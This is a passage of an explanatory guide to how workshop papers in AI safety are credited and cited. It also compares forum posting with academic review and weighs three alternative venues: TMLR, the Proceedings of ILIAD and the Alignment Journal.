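Funders outside computing may find even main-conference papers unfamiliar. Some parts of computing now review papers through a journal before presenting them at a conference, and Amato and colleagues say funding bodies and others recognise these papers more consistently. A specialist AI safety funder can read a workshop paper and judge the idea, but a government agency that expects journal articles may give the paper no credit. With either funder, the applicant could describe the result in the proposal and mention the workshop only briefly.

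### How much credit is fair

The best argument for giving workshop papers credit is that someone outside the project has reviewed them, which isn't required for a blog post or preprint. But the review may be light, and its quality varies between workshops. An acceptance should therefore raise a reader's opinion of an unknown paper only a little, and reading the paper is a much better way to judge it.

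A workshop paper also shows that its author can finish a project. Many independent projects never get past results and an outline, so an employer can reasonably prefer someone who met a deadline. The paper is weaker evidence now that AI systems can write acceptable workshop papers, but it still counts if the applicant can answer detailed questions about the experiments.

Critics can also point to the lack of proceedings. This matters to a committee that needs a permanent record, because an organiser might take down a workshop's website after a few years. It matters much less if the paper is also on OpenReview or arXiv. Amato and colleagues recommend that authors link preprints to the final reviewed version, since readers may otherwise unknowingly cite an old draft.

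The large number of workshops makes it easy to pad a CV, because an author could list one study three times, as two workshop papers and a preprint. A fair CV would list the study once and name both workshops in that entry. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking for a candidate's best one or two papers, as the CRA recommends, because duplicates then don't help the candidate.

Meeting experts is probably the most valuable part of a workshop, but it's a poor reason for an evaluator to give credit. The benefit should show up in the author's later work, references and collaborations, which evaluators can judge directly.

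### Why "published at NeurIPS" is wrong

Saying that a workshop paper was "published at NeurIPS" wrongly implies that the conference's reviewers accepted it and that it appears in the conference's proceedings. The workshop's organisers accept the papers, and Zamzmi and colleagues write, "All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival and therefore do not appear in proceedings." Algoverse's announcement of 60 papers "accepted" by NeurIPS shows how misleading it can be to leave out "workshop".

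The NeurIPS template has the right format for workshop papers. According to the notes in the Overleaf copy, workshop authors must enter the workshop's title as well as their paper's. The style file then prints the conference's name, followed by "Workshop:" and the workshop's title. If an author uses the main-conference setting by mistake, the paper looks like a conference publication.

For example, the two researchers who studied how a language model does arithmetic (an invented pair) could cite their paper from Seoul like this:

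> A. Author and B. Author (2026). *How a Small Language Model Adds Numbers*. Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026. Non-archival.

They should not cite it like this:

> A. Author and B. Author (2026). *How a Small Language Model Adds Numbers*. In *Proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning*.

Listing the paper only as "ICML 2026" would be nearly as misleading, since most readers would take that to mean the main conference. The authors can add "spotlight" or "oral" if the organisers chose the paper for one, but should keep the workshop's name beside it. Otherwise, readers may think it was a spotlight at the main conference, which is far rarer.

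If NeurIPS later accepts the paper for its main conference, the authors should cite that version and can mention the workshop in a note. Jagielski, in *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, gives the same advice to others who cite such work. He thinks the conference version is always safe to cite, although he usually prefers to read the arXiv version because authors keep it up to date. This is one researcher's opinion, and he admits that any answer will start an argument.

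If a workshop has its own proceedings, authors should cite their papers as appearing there, not in the conference's proceedings. NeurIPS said in its older advice to organisers that it would not publish workshop proceedings, and that organisers who wanted them would have to set them up themselves.

### Should alignment researchers seek academic venues at all?

Much of the early work on alignment appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, websites where researchers post and discuss ideas. Some alignment researchers still see little reason to go through academic review. ILIAD (2025), an organisation that supports mathematical research on alignment, describes the complaints on each side without naming who makes them.

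Some academics find alignment research sloppy. They complain that it reinvents known results, neglects earlier literature and fails to answer the best criticism. Some alignment researchers reply that academic work is too slow and incremental, avoids the hard problems and cares too much about credentials. They also think academics are reluctant to criticise misleading work in public. ILIAD sees substantial truth in many of these complaints but thinks people often aim them at the wrong targets.

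Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are on the academic side to the extent that they are building a journal for alignment research, the Alignment Journal. Its advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated the technique of training language models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its senior editors, is a former research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has profiles on both forums. These people evidently think alignment needs a reviewed venue, but they don't necessarily want researchers to stop posting online.

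Yoshua Bengio is a well-known supporter of relying on preprints, though his praise of arXiv is about machine learning in general and he isn't arguing for abandoning conferences. Jagielski prefers reading papers on arXiv but points out that if everyone cites the first version online, people have a reason to post a rushed paper just to claim an idea.

The forums' clearest advantage is speed. Readers can comment within hours, while a main conference takes months to decide. A post also attracts the people most interested in it, who may spot an error that an editor's three chosen reviewers would miss. But nobody has to read a forum post. ILIAD argues that a good journal makes at least one expert read a neglected paper carefully and pushes the author to compare it with existing work.

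The choice also depends on the subject. Machine-learning conferences suit experiments on current models. In ILIAD's view, abstract and long-term alignment research has no good academic venue, because the conferences favour near-term problems that researchers can study by experiment. Someone with a theorem about future systems may have found better readers on a forum than at any NeurIPS workshop.

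Researchers can put a paper on arXiv, discuss it on a forum and submit it to a non-archival workshop in the same week, so they rarely have to choose between them. If the paper already exists, formatting it and replying to comments takes little extra time. Turning a rough forum post into a paper takes much longer, and is probably worth it only if the author needs academic credit or wants readers who don't use the forums.

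### Three alternatives to a workshop

Researchers who want more thorough review than a workshop offers, without waiting for a main conference, have at least three other options. Reviewers at each one check whether a paper is sound, but the options differ in how useful a paper has to be.

| | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) | Proceedings of ILIAD | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
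| How useful the paper must be | Some readers would find it interesting | A few researchers would find it much more useful than existing work | Some alignment researchers should read it before anything else |
| Main subjects | Machine learning | Alignment research without another good venue | Theory and principles of alignment |
| Can authors publish the same paper elsewhere later? | No, it is a journal publication | Yes | No |
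| State | Accepts papers all year | First issue published in 2025, second announced | Invited papers only, with open submissions planned for October 2026 |

According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some readers would be interested in the findings and could understand them. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or make smaller claims. Reviewers who aren't sure whether a paper is interesting should assume that it is.

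TMLR deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". A paper that reruns a published experiment as a class exercise would probably fail, but a systematic study of when the published method stops working could pass. Many safety workshops say they want similar work, but TMLR tests the evidence more strictly. Acceptance therefore means that the claims held up under review, but not necessarily that the result is important. The journal gives separate labels, such as "Featured" and "Outstanding", to papers that its editors think are especially good.

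TMLR's standing with evaluators is mixed. Washington State University's list includes the older *Journal of Machine Learning Research* but not TMLR, and in machine learning CSRankings counts only conferences. NeurIPS gives TMLR more weight, and 64 of the 88 journal papers it chose for presentation at this year's main conference came from there (NeurIPS, 2026). An independent researcher can therefore present at the main conference without passing its review, though the paper is still a TMLR publication. Solo authors also have to fit within the journal's yearly quota.

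The first issue of the Proceedings of ILIAD contained nine papers from a 2024 conference of about 120 people in Berkeley. The organisers acknowledged that people often reviewed subjects they didn't know, because they randomly assigned each submitter two other papers to review. They also said that they found it hard to keep a consistent standard, and that they took more than eight months to publish the issue after the conference, far longer than NeurIPS takes to review a paper. These flaws make acceptance in the first issue rather weak evidence of quality.

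For the second issue, ILIAD planned to finish reviewing within two months and to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Three useful reviews for each of 25 submissions would cost $15,000. Reviewing the 742 papers that the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop sent to reviewers in 2026 would cost about $445,000 at the same rate, so paying reviewers is much easier for a small venue.

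The organisers also planned to print a "reviewer abstract" beside the authors' own, in which a reviewer describes what they would have liked to know before reading the paper. This could help an employer or funder more than the acceptance, because it would give them a specialist's opinion in a paragraph. It is unclear whether the second issue has come out.

**The Alignment Journal.** ILIAD said in 2025 that it might start an archival journal if the proceedings went well. The Alignment Journal, which calls ILIAD its sister project, now has eight senior editors, seven advisers and philanthropic funding for its first year. It judges papers on correctness, insight and value, and says a paper's main claim should still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems, impossibility proofs and precise conceptual arguments qualify, and the editors want more negative results.

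The editors would reject most safety workshop papers without review. They do this with any interpretability paper that only reports what its authors found in a model, most benchmark papers, and tests of models' abilities that come without a theoretical advance. Redwood Research's well-known study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with names might have been rejected on these grounds. Skalse and Abate's proof about the limits of numerical rewards, from the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, looks like a much better fit.

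The editors will consider an expanded version of a workshop paper only if it goes much further than the original. New theoretical results or major new insights may be enough, but adding omitted proofs or repeating the experiments with small changes is not. Authors must tell the editors about the earlier version. They must also post the paper publicly under their names before submitting it, so the journal can't give authors without a well-known employer the anonymity that double-blind workshops try to provide.

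TMLR is the realistic choice for the two researchers with the arithmetic study. ILIAD told a reader in 2025 that it generally avoids subjects that already have good journals, including almost all interpretability, and the Alignment Journal would want a broader claim than how one model adds numbers. TMLR would ask whether the experiments support their claims about that model, and would let them narrow those claims if the evidence didn't fully support them. The Alignment Journal is worth considering for a theorist without a university post, but it is too new for a tenure committee or a general employer to know what an acceptance there means.
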